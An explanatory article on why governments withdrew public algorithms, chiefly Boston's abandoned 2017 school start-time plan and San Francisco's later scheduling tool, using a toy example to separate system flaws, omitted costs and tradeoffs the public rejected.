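# Public-sector algorithms reversed after backlash: flawed systems and rejected tradeoffs

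## Flaws, omitted costs and rejected tradeoffs

Governments have used computer models to propose school hours, award exam grades, set housing targets for towns and select benefit claimants for investigation. In each of these areas, a government has later withdrawn a model after protests, an audit or a court order. Some models didn't work as intended, some didn't account for a loss that mattered to people, and others worked correctly but produced results that the public rejected.

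A *reversal* is a public body's withdrawal, suspension or replacement of a system it had adopted or announced. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) counted 61 cancelled government systems across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 public and private algorithms that critics wanted abandoned and found that 24 had been. This share doesn't measure how often protest succeeds, because the researchers favored cases with plenty of public documentation.

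### Objectives, weights and constraints

An optimization program searches a set of possible decisions for the one that makes a score, called the *objective*, as large or as small as possible. The objective is often a sum of several aims, each with a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. A *constraint* is a condition that every permitted decision must meet.

People cannot search all the possible school schedules by hand. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) consider ten San Francisco schools and three possible start times. Their only hard constraint is that each school gets exactly one start time, so even this small problem has 59,049 possible schedules. They treat people's preferences as separate from the set of possible schedules and as belonging to whoever makes the decision. They also think that choosing the right objectives,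 constraints and tradeoffs is often harder than solving the model.

Some government systems predict a grade or a person's risk of fraud instead of searching. The same terms apply to them, because someone chose what they should predict and which mistakes to count. They usually predict a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats every objective as a proxy for the true aim, and gives the example of policing models that forecast where crime is most likely to occur.

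When aims conflict, no solution is best on all of them. The *tradeoff curve* is the set of solutions where doing better on one aim means doing worse on another.

### Two schools and ten buses

Many districts spread their start times across the morning so that one bus can serve several schools, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times*, the paper behind Boston's abandoned 2017 start-time plan. In an invented district, the same ten buses serve two schools. The high school has 1,000 families, with one teenager each, and starts at 7:30, while the elementary school has 600 families and starts at 8:30.

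Teenagers do badly with early school starts. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends starting middle and high schools at 8:30 or later, but also that changing start times has social costs. Suppose the district first counts only buses and sleep, at $120,000 for each extra bus and $1,000 for each teenager who starts early. Starting both schools at 8:30 needs ten more buses. Swapping the two schools' start times needs no extra buses, and no teenager starts early. Later the district adds a cost of $1,000 for every family whose hours change.

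| Schedule | Extra buses | Teenagers starting early | Families whose hours change | Cost, first objective | Cost with the added charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old schedule | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Both at 8:30 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | $1.2m | $2.2m |
| Swap the two | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | $0 | $1.6m |
| Both at 7:30 | 10 | 1,000 | 600 | $2.2m | $2.8m |

The swap is easily the cheapest schedule under the first objective, but the old schedule is cheapest under the second, even though the buses and children are the same. Under the second objective, the swap remains cheapest until the charge reaches $625 per family, when the total for 1,600 families equals $1.0m.

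Adding a penalty for changed hours also alters the tradeoff curve. If buses and sleep are the only aims, the swap is best on both, so it is the only schedule on the curve. Once changed hours count as a third aim, the old schedule and the 8:30 start for both schools are also on the curve, since each is better than the swap on that aim. Starting both schools at 7:30 is never on the curve. It is worse than the old schedule on buses and changed hours and no better on sleep, so no set of positive weights could make it the best choice.

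### Three grounds for reversal

Public anger looks much the same whatever caused it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) recounts how chants in the street led the British government to drop the algorithm that set England's 2020 exam grades. An analyst could not have told from the chants alone whether the algorithm was broken, and would have needed to ask questions about the system itself.

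**Did the system achieve its makers' aim when tested on the inputs it would get in use?** If not, the ground for reversal is a *system flaw*, an error that makes a system fail at that aim or makes its use unlawful. In the toy district, the high school buses now run before 7:30 on empty roads, but after a swap they would run an hour later in rush-hour traffic. A model that used the early travel times would calculate that ten buses are enough, and the buses would arrive late.

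In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that we should ask whether a product works before weighing its costs and benefits, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh. They sorted 283 reported failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and false or inflated claims about what a product can do. One of their cases is MIDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The condition about real inputs matters because even an informative test beforehand may miss malfunctions that appear only in real use, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns of general-purpose AI.

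Unlawfulness belongs under the same ground because a public body cannot achieve anything with a system it is not allowed to use. After Arkansas began to allocate home care hours by algorithm, it cut them for many people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain to one beneficiary why their hours had gone down. A state court invalidated the system, and Arkansas gave it up three years after that beneficiary complained.

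An *omitted cost* is a loss that people care about but the objective leaves out. The first version of the toy objective left out the burden on families that must rearrange their mornings, which in effect gave that burden a weight of zero. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in a study of whether machine predictions could improve judges' decisions about where defendants await trial. It treats the gains as dependent on specifying which payoffs count.

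*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and who gives a machine an objective that covers only some of them. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because any resource still spent on it could go to an attribute that the objective includes. In one example, four attributes have equal value and their squares can sum to at most 100. The best division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A machine told to maximize only two of them raises each to about 7.1 and, if the floor is zero, leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14. The proof does not cover the two-school district, which has only a handful of schedules to choose from, but the outcome there is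 similar in that the swap changes the hours of all 1,600 families, more than any other schedule does.

A stronger optimizer makes this worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, outcome-based objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior would be safe. School scheduling is very far from those conditions, but a good search can still find a bad schedule that a clerk would never have stumbled on.

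Asking people in advance what they care about helps less than one might hope. Drossman and colleagues had language models play principals, parents and other interested parties, each with fixed preferences, and discuss the schedule with an optimization assistant. A single exchange produced the schedule the simulated person valued most in 17% of cases, even when that person tried to share everything at the start, compared with 65% for a full conversation. Real parents are probably less consistent than simulated ones, and they too may realize what they object to only when they see a concrete proposal.

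A **rejected tradeoff** is an exchange of losses for gains that the system computed correctly and people refuse. An objection is of this kind if it would survive correcting both the flaw and the omission. Suppose the toy district fixes its travel times and adds a $500 charge for changed hours. The swap still costs less than the old schedule, at $0.8m against $1.0m, but the district may well face the same crowd at the same meeting.

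The crowd would have a reason to object. If the new hours cost each family $500 and the later start is worth $1,000 to each high school family, the 1,000 high school families come out $500,000 ahead. The 600 elementary families lose $300,000 and gain nothing. The net gain is $200,000, so the winners could in principle pay the losers in full and keep that sum. Economists call such a change Kaldor–Hicks efficient. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, objects that the redistribution in this argument is fictional, and a school timetable gives one set of parents no way to pay another. An elementary school parent could therefore understand the calculation and still oppose the swap.

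Other people object to weighing such harms against savings at all. They might hold that no six-year-old should wait for a bus in the dark, however much money it saves. Manski finds that moral philosophers often reason this way, ruling out unacceptable policies first and comparing consequences only among the rest. In optimization terms, these objectors want a constraint instead of the weight the district offered.

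Unequal results alone do not show whether a system is flawed or makes a tradeoff that people reject. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyzed rules that allocate a scarce service by rank, starting with the neediest category and working down until the budget runs out. With 100 places, 100 people in the top category and 100 in the next, everyone in the first group gets a place and nobody in the second does. Even assuming no discrimination within any category, they showed that relative gaps between social groups can grow without limit as the service gets scarcer, because the groups are spread unevenly across the categories. Fixed quotas give every category some places but turn away some of the neediest people. If the law forbids the resulting disparity, the system has a flaw. Otherwise, the disparity is a consequence of the chosen rule that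 people may accept or reject.

One case can involve all three grounds. The toy district could run its model on the wrong travel times, leave out the effect on families' mornings, and then, after fixing both, find that parents still reject the tradeoff. The order of the questions matters because a flawed system misrepresents the tradeoff, and nobody can tell whether people would reject the real one until they have seen it.

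### What makes a tradeoff correct

A tradeoff is correct when the system has estimated the gains and losses accurately and its solution lies on the tradeoff curve. Specialists can check both conditions and can prove the second. If every aim has a positive weight, the solution with the lowest weighted sum always lies on the curve, because any solution that did better on one aim and no worse on the rest would have a lower sum.

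Once changed hours count, the old schedule, the swap and the 8:30 start for both schools all lie on the curve, and the proof cannot rank them without weights. In the 1930s some economists tried to go no further than identifying the options on the curve, to avoid weighing one person's loss against another's. Manski reviews that attempt and its critics, who concluded that the curve alone cannot settle a choice of policy, and cites the economist Paul Samuelson for the view that the value judgments should come from society. Similarly, *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) explains how weights combine several measures into one verdict but deliberately does not say how to set them.

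Adding constraints does not remove the need to choose. A district might want to require that no teenager start early, that no family's hours change and that the bus budget stay the same, but no schedule in the toy example meets all three conditions. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a study of how to draw school zones, found that imposing every ideal constraint often leaves no solution, so people must decide which ones to relax.

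A government's choices imply weights even if it never writes them down. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimated how much each household would gain from Mexico's PROGRESA anti-poverty program, then inferred the weights that would justify the program's ranking of households. Indigenous households were more likely to get the money, but they also benefited so much more from it that the ranking implied no extra weight on their welfare, and perhaps a lower one. By the same reasoning, a hypothetical school board that agrees an early start costs a teenager $1,000 but keeps the old schedule acts as if changed hours cost each family at least $625. The board may never have considered that figure, and may have kept the schedule only because it disliked the meeting about changing it.

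Weights therefore need to be set by a legitimate decision, and there are practical ways to make one. In a participatory budgeting method that *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes, residents distribute points among values, and each value's share of the points sets its share of the money. When "curiosity and interest" received 19% of the points, it got 19% of the part of the budget decided by deliberation. For algorithms in public space, *The urban right to AI* (2026) tests legitimacy by whether citizens have real authority and whether people are protected from discriminatory, punitive or extractive arrangements. A vote addresses only the first test. In the toy district, high school families outnumber elementary families by 1,000 to 600, so they could win a vote for the swap at any weight they liked, and the elementary families would still be the ones made worse off.

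## Boston's school start-time plan, 2017

In December 2017, Boston Public Schools announced new start times for most of its schools, then dropped the plan about two weeks later. Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT professor, and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, had written the optimization program behind it. Boston kept the bus routes that the same team had redrawn months earlier. Reporters who wrote that the algorithm had "flopped" were referring to the start times.

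### Why start times drive bus costs

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. In a district survey, parents and staff most often preferred start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but if every school had started then, each bus could have served only one school. The district warned that changing a single school's time would affect other schools' routes or "dramatically increase costs", according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), an explainer on the news site Boston.com. Boston already spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport.

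In 1990 the city sorted its schools into three groups that were supposed to trade start times every five years. Nobody enforced the rotation, and most schools kept their 1990 start times. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00. Nearly half the schools had recently lengthened their day by 40 minutes, so a third of elementary students didn't get out until 4:10, and parents complained that young children were walking home in the dark. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighborhoods, and that poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

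In late 2016 the district put off changing the times because it wanted more analysis and consultation. The following spring it ran a contest, with $15,000 in prize money, for programs to route the buses and propose bell times. The MIT team won both parts. In The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, the law professor Ellen Goodman notes that the contest was entirely technical and did not require entrants to build anything that would let the public try out the model.

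### The bus routes that Boston kept

The team named its routing program BiRD, for Bi-objective Routing Decomposition. It starts by planning each school separately. The program assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as it can while keeping walks short. It then generates many possible bus trips and picks a set that covers every stop. Fewer trips mean longer rides, so a weight sets how much riding time counts relative to the number of trips. Repeating this step with different weights produces several candidate routings for each school, some with a few long trips and others with more short ones.

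Earlier methods typically chose the best routing for each school and only then tried to chain trips together. BiRD instead chooses among candidate routings for each school by comparing combinations across the whole city. Suppose four buses reach one school at 7:30, take ten minutes to unload and need twelve more to reach the first stops of a second school, where they are due at 8:30. That leaves 38 minutes for each trip. The second school could use three 40-minute trips or four 30-minute trips. Three trips would need fewer buses for that school alone, but the four buses could not finish them on time, so the district would need three more buses, seven in all. With the 30-minute trips, the same four buses can serve both schools.

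At the scale of a city, this becomes a network problem. Buses leave a depot, run a chain of trips and return. Exactly one bus must serve each trip in the chosen routings, and the goal is to use as few buses as possible. With 200 schools and five candidate routings for each, the problem has about two million whole-number variables, and commercial software solves it in under two hours. On simulated districts, offering two candidates per school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20%. BiRD matched or beat existing methods on all but one of 52 test problems.

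The researchers found a solution for Boston that used 530 buses, compared with 650 on the district's hand-drawn routes, and estimated that it would save $10 million to $15 million. Their program did the routing in 30 minutes, a job that had taken ten staff members 3,000 hours. The district moved more cautiously and took 50 buses off the road in the fall of 2017. The researchers estimated that this saved almost $5 million a year, and Goodman later put the figure at $3 million to $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Buses drove a million fewer miles that year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), and Will Eger, who worked on the project for the district, said that rides and walks to the stop had not become longer. After two years, The 74, an education news outlet, reported that the district was running nearly 400 fewer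 trips.

The routes therefore passed a test on real streets with real children. The bell times never had one, because no school ever used them.

### From bus routes to bell times

The final plan used ten start times, every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30. With 125 schools, that allows 10<sup>125</sup> possible schedules, too many to route the buses for each one and calculate its cost. The researchers therefore built a proxy for bus costs, based on pairs of schools, that a computer could calculate quickly.

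They start with two bus trips, one for each school, and ask how well a single bus could do both at given bell times. If the second trip begins as soon as the first ends, the pair scores −1. As the gap grows, the score rises in a straight line to 0, which it reaches at a chosen limit T:

score = −(T − gap) / T

With a limit of 20 minutes, for example, a five-minute gap scores −0.75. The score is also 0 if no bus could do both trips. Adding up the scores for every trip in every candidate routing gives a total for that pair of schools at that pair of times, and a low total means the schools can easily share buses.

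However, because the scores compare only two schools at a time, schedules based on them tend to have too few schools at the early and late ends of the morning, so the district needs more buses. The researchers corrected this by adding a reward for spreading start times out. With this reward, some schools have to start very early or very late, and the other aims in the objective determine which ones.

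Those aims came from consultations the district began in 2016. Officials wanted as many high school students as possible to start after 8:00 and as few elementary students as possible to finish after 4:00. They also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education students, put the bus savings into classrooms, and do all of this equitably. The program minimizes a weighted sum of these aims, and the researchers explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs for the district. They could also add constraints, such as preventing large neighboring high schools from letting out at the same time and crowding the same transit stops.

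None of the four aims was to keep young children from starting school too early. An elementary school that opens at 7:15 meets the 4:00 test as well as one that opens at 8:30. Other schools had to fill the early slots that high schools left. The public broadcaster GBH (2017) reported that the district said it had to start elementary schools as early as 7:15 so that teenagers could start later.

The program starts with any set of bell times, picks a school at random and finds its best time while the others stay fixed. It repeats this until no single move helps, then starts again from other random schedules and keeps the best result. The researchers could also move several schools together, but on simulated districts the restarts mattered more. Moving two or more schools at once might still improve a finished schedule, so the method cannot prove that it has found the best one. The team labeled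 the schedule that Boston chose "Optimal", which was probably close to the truth, and there is no record of parents objecting that a slightly better one existed.

### What the plan would have changed

The plan would have changed start times at 84% of the city's schools. The office of Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, counted 17 elementary schools whose start times would shift by two hours or more, and some would have gone from 9:30 to 7:15.

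| Share of students | 2017 | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

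The plan did what officials had asked of it on sleep and late dismissals. Its effect on racial equity depends on which families are counted. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, the second part of Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review, describes the district's own equity analysis, which found that about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. At the time, that hour was the most common start only for white students, and just 39% of them had it. But *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, a reply to the analysis from the parents' group QUEST, says that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose starts in that hour.

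Both can be true if Goodman's figure covers all grades and the critics were counting elementary schools. If just under half of elementary students started before 8:00 and about 15% still finished after 4:00, only about a third could start in the hour that parents wanted. High school students, who were moving out of the earliest slots, would then account for the overall improvement. The published figures support this reading but don't settle the question. If it is right, the plan was equal across races within each age group and moved popular start times from younger children to older ones.

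It is also unclear whether anyone aimed for the racial balance. Goodman writes that the model optimized for it, but Superintendent Tommy Chang told parents that the new times would be more balanced because "race was not used as a factor". The researchers' appendix does contain a formula for equity, the squared difference between two groups' average dislike of their assigned times. That measure reaches its ideal value of zero when the groups are equally happy or equally miserable. QUEST made much the same point when it asked whether a plan that spreads hardship equitably is a good plan.

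Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free up to $18 million for classrooms. Goodman writes that Boston lost up to $15 million a year in savings when it abandoned the start times. District officials promised savings without naming a sum, according to the Boston.com explainer. All of these are forecasts, separate from the $5 million that the new routes were already saving and from the $10 million to $15 million that the MIT team thought full use of its routes could save without changing bell times. The largest cut the team described, to 450 buses, also required new bell times.

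### From approval to withdrawal

The School Committee, a board appointed by the mayor, heard the case for change on November 15. In the slides, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), Boston Public Schools claimed to have engaged about 20,000 people. Roughly half of that number were website views. The rest included 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey, 1,660 people who used an online feedback form and a few hundred who came to meetings.

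On December 6 the committee unanimously approved a policy that future bell times should optimize the district's stated aims. The district announced the schedule the next day, as CBS News' *More Boston Students Get Later School Day* reported, and families could see what the policy meant for their school. On December 13 opponents filled a committee meeting, where more than 80 parents, students and officials signed up to complain. Some parents jeered as Chang spoke, and protest signs read "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". An online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures.

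Chang wrote to families on December 15 that the policy was "a sound one", but he opened the schedule to revision and promised final times in mid-January. Wu said the same day that she would vote against the school budget if the committee went ahead with the schedule as proposed, and four other councilors joined her in asking the district to reconsider. The district then held ten public meetings in four days. At one in the Neponset part of Dorchester, people filled the hall and argued for nearly three hours, according to the Dorchester Reporter (2017), a local newspaper. On December 22, sixteen days after the vote, Chang withdrew the new times. In his letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he still defended the plan's goals but conceded that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we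 intended".

### Who protested and who answered the survey

Many of the objections were practical. One mother said at the December 13 meeting that a child who wakes at six for a 7:15 start would be napping by three. Another, a single mother of five, could not afford after-school care and asked who would pay for it once school ended earlier. Johannah Haney, a parent and writer, calculated that care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. Families with children in different schools faced as many as three bus schedules. Some parents of teenagers complained that later dismissals would cut into jobs and activities.

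Chang answered the critics partly by pointing out that existing start times favored white elementary students. GBH described the audience for this argument as mostly white. The MIT team had a photograph of protesting parents, nearly all of them white, though only about 15% of the district's students were white. The team also noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city.

This is evidence of who attended, but much weaker evidence of who opposed the plan, because many working parents lack the time and confidence to attend an evening meeting. The NAACP's Boston branch, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and an East Boston community council opposed it in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*. They supported later high school starts, but objected that parents of color more often had low-wage jobs with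 little flexibility, and so would struggle most with a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. By their count, more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Parents and teachers in Mattapan, a largely Black neighborhood, also called the changes disruptive.

The survey reached people who would never go to a meeting, but response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Parents and staff scored each start time from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favorite time counted as 1 and the least favorite as 0, then averaged them by school, with parents counting twice as much as staff. They also added three imaginary parents with average citywide opinions to every school, so that a handful of answers could not determine a school's score alone. They concluded that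 the survey could not show whether richer and poorer households wanted different times for their younger children because of their work schedules, which was the question the joint statement's complaint depended on.

Even among people who answered, preferences conflicted within schools. At one large elementary school, 76 parents responded, and every possible start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The MIT team found that raising the average preference score even slightly could take dozens of extra buses. The district concluded that it could not please everyone and dropped the score as a goal in favor of broader aims. Its slides quoted a parent who suggested taking preferences "largely off the table".

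That was a reasonable response to disagreement about the ideal start time. But the survey covered only how people felt about each time, not how hard a change would be for them. A parent who likes 8:00 and 9:00 equally may still have arranged a job, a second child's drop-off and a babysitter around one of them. The district had heard such worries. The November slides, from three weeks before the vote, quoted a teacher at a late-starting school as saying "please don't change us!"

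### Did families refuse a better and fairer plan?

The MIT team thought so, and Joi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, came to agree after first taking the other side. On December 22 the Boston Globe published an opinion piece by Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, who urged readers to blame the city's political process for the plan instead of the algorithm. The district withdrew the times that day, and the two celebrated. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that Delarue and Martin then wrote to say politely that he and Crockford didn't have the whole story. They showed the two the photograph of the protesters and explained how the plan would have helped teenagers and made the times fairer to poorer families.

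Ito came to think that the protest had stopped the first real improvement in Boston's busing in decades. He argued that people would have agreed the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the program was optimizing for. Families who gained probably paid less attention than families who lost. The Boston Teachers Union gave this some support when it called the withdrawal difficult news for the families who had welcomed later high school starts and for many schools that finished after 4:10.

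Better explanation would surely have helped. The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers adjust the priorities and see how the tradeoffs changed, and Ito thinks the district could have used one from the beginning. But Ito's analogy to self-driving cars suggests that explanation might not have been enough. In an experiment at the Media Lab, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians, but said they would never buy one, even though they understood the tradeoff. Parents who agreed that the schedule was better for Boston could likewise have kept fighting the 7:15 start at their own child's school.

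The plan was also not clearly better for young children. Nearly half of all elementary students were about to start before 8:00, and Chang and committee members acknowledged that little research existed on how such early starts affect them. Planners could estimate the benefit to teenagers from strong evidence on sleep, but they had no comparable estimate of the effect on younger children. Given that uncertainty, it is hard to call their parents' refusal a misunderstanding.

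The main sources for this reading had also built the plan. Bertsimas had started a company, Dynamic Ideas, that developed school transport software, and INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reported that it was in talks with almost 30 districts. That doesn't make the team's figures wrong, and Martin spoke generously about families' concerns, telling Education Week (2019) that start times were "about the life of parents" as well as buses.

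### The dropped goal of minimizing change

Goodman's reading begins with officials' own statement to the School Committee that they had considered a goal of "minimizing overall change in the system" but had put later high school start times, earlier elementary dismissals, special education and lower costs ahead of it. The district left the burden of change out of the objective even though it knew about it and had acknowledged in an equity statement that change might be especially hard for lower-income families.

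The program could easily have included a goal of limiting changes to start times, which the researchers' appendix lists first among the objectives they explored with the district. It needs only a penalty for each start time that differs from a school's current one, and the district can choose how the penalty depends on the size of the move. A flat penalty per school treats a 15-minute change and a two-hour change alike. If the penalty grows with the square of the move, one school that moves two hours adds as much as four schools that move one hour each, so the program will avoid the extreme moves that angered people most. Wu proposed that no school should move by more than an hour in a year, a constraint the program could meet by excluding every start time more than an hour from a school's current one.

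It is harder to say what a schedule that kept more of the old times would have sacrificed, because the researchers plotted the number of buses against parents' preference scores but not against disruption. Chang insisted that any meaningful change would affect most schools. Goodman accepts that keeping more of the old times would have preserved more of their unfairness, but thinks the public, including people who stood to gain in the longer term, might still have chosen a slower or smaller reform if officials had let them work with the model before release.

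The dispute was partly about what equity meant. Goodman lists several possibilities. A district could divide the unpopular start times equally among racial groups, divide the disruption equally, or give the best times to the families who need them most. Boston's analysis concentrated on the first. The civil rights groups were asking for something close to the third, because a 1:15 dismissal is an annoyance for a parent who can work from home, but an hourly worker may lose their job over it. Reweighting start times by race would not have satisfied them if it ignored that difference.

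Goodman's account fits the record better than Ito's. Chang gave disruption as the reason for the withdrawal, many parents complained about it, and civil rights groups that had no advantage to defend argued that it would fall hardest on the poor. The plan was reversed mainly because it omitted a cost that mattered a great deal to the public. The omission was unusual because officials had made it on purpose, in effect giving disruption a weight of zero.

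Some people would probably have opposed the plan even if the algorithm had been given a better objective. Some objected to the tradeoff itself. The councilors wrote that later high schools "should not come at the expense of elementary school students and their families". After the withdrawal, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee said in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* that the transportation budget should not be balanced on the youngest children. Others objected to how the district had made its decision. Roy Lincoln Karp, a parent, wrote in *The algorithm method is a problem* that "You can't get to a good place in a bad way." The district did not propose a gentler schedule, so it is unknown how many people would have refused one.

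### Boston since 2017

Chang's letter promised a new schedule for future years. He left six months after withdrawing the times, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*. In December 2018 the City Council held a hearing on replacing the appointed School Committee with an elected one. A co-founder of a group formed to fight the start times told the Globe that many families felt unheard. In 2019 Bertsimas and colleagues described the plan as delayed while the district adjusted the weights and constraints, and said that the families' "legitimate concerns" could be added to the same model as objectives.

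The district kept working with the MIT team on transport, and in 2021 it used a simplified version of a later algorithm to assign students to schools for its summer program. Bertsimas and Delarue describe that work in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*. It did not revive the start-time plan. Delarue's later account of the Boston project for UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, still ends with the district shelving the plan. By then the researchers had moved on to San Francisco, where they gave officials more control over the search for a schedule.

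Late buses remain a complaint in Boston, although better on-time performance was one of the district's original goals for the routing program. Wintersmith (2026), in *Boston Public School parents rail about late school buses at hearing*, reported that parents were still protesting about late arrivals in March 2026. Adame and Hassan (2026), in *Parents, students approach Boston's first day of school with excitement*, called punctuality a "perennial issue" that September. The routes may be partly to blame, since the model treats travel times as fixed and known. The researchers padded the schedule by having buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell and warned that no estimate would make every bus punctual. At the March hearing, the district's head of transportation proposed hiring and training more drivers.

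## San Francisco's two school algorithms

In 2021 the San Francisco Unified School District used an optimization program to choose new school start times, which it still uses. In 2018 its school board had voted to replace a different algorithm, the one that assigns children to schools. Researchers then helped the district design a successor, and like the start-time team, they gave officials ways to explore many possible solutions. The district never put the successor into use, and in October 2026 it was still assigning elementary students with the old system.

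### Faster schedules and a spreadsheet

The start-time project began in December 2020, when the district's chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue, who had helped design the schedule that Boston withdrew three years earlier. A 2019 California law, Senate Bill 328, banned middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and San Francisco had until July 2022 to comply. Delarue worked with Zhen Lian and with Sébastien Martin, another member of the Boston team.

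In an earlier abstract of the team's paper, Lian describes a deadlock in such projects, where officials know which objectives and constraints matter but cannot solve the problem, and researchers can solve it but do not know what matters. The researchers had explored the tradeoffs for the district in Boston, but they wanted San Francisco officials to explore them themselves, which required a much faster program.

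The new program was faster because it used a simpler estimate of bus costs. UVA Darden reports that it could produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Boston's estimate scored pairs of schools by how well one bus could serve both. Drossman and colleagues, who later tested language-model assistants on a ten-school version of the San Francisco problem, estimated costs much more crudely, by how evenly a schedule spreads students across the three start times. If a bus can serve one school in each slot, the busiest slot determines how many buses the district needs. The ten schools have 5,857 students, so the busiest slot must hold at least 1,953 of them, and a schedule that comes close to that minimum is probably cheap to run.

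A rough estimate will sometimes rank two schedules in the wrong order, which would be a serious fault if the program had to find the single best schedule. Delarue said the team only wanted schedules that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget. Three start times and 133 schools allow about 3 × 10<sup>63</sup> possible schedules. The researchers narrowed these to a few thousand good ones and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the conditions they wanted, and the tool returned the best schedules that met them.

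In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) justify this design with a small mathematical model of officials and researchers who each need the other's results before they can continue. In the model, reducing that dependence helps more than making either team faster. For example, if each revision of a schedule takes 30 minutes of computing and then a week's wait for the next meeting, a program that runs a hundred times faster saves less than half an hour, but a spreadsheet that officials can use without the researchers avoids the week's wait.

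### The schedule that San Francisco chose

In August 2021 the district moved its schools to three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, far enough apart for one bus to serve three schools. Before the pandemic it had used 18 or 19 start times, depending on the source. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* lists four goals for the change: spend less on buses, start older students later, give teachers a weekly early release day for planning, and change as little as possible for families, especially at elementary schools. Boston officials had considered a goal like the last one and dropped it.

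Before choosing a schedule, the district decided that high schools would start at 8:40 and middle schools at 9:30, which satisfied the law and left mainly the elementary schools to schedule. K-8 schools could take an extra year to move their middle grades, and SFUSD (2022) named three that would move in the fall of 2022.

When SFUSD (2021) announced the schedule, it gave the size of the changes at 127 schools:

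| Change in start time | Schools |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Less than 10 minutes | 9 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 18 |
| 40 to 50 minutes | 37 |
| An hour or more | 15 |

So 38% of the schools kept their start times, compared with 16% under Boston's plan. Delarue and colleagues write that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools, presumably because the district also standardized the length of the school day and added the early release.

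Many young children still got early starts. In the 2025–26 timetable, 27 of the 72 schools with elementary grades start at 7:50. Boston's plan would have started a somewhat larger share, just under half of elementary students, before 8:00. It would also have started the earliest schools at 7:15 and shifted some schools' start times by two hours or more.

San Francisco's school district calculated that the most drastic schedule would save $5.1 million a year on buses and that the one it adopted would save about $3 million. By those figures, it gave up about $2.1 million a year for its other aims. Delarue and colleagues later put the yearly saving from the adopted schedule at more than $5 million, and UVA Darden put it at nearly $5.5 million. The gap is hard to explain unless the district's forecast was cautious or the researchers counted savings that the district had left out.

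### What families thought a year later

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff about the new times at its elementary and K–8 schools, but not at the separate middle and high schools, whose students were supposed to benefit most.

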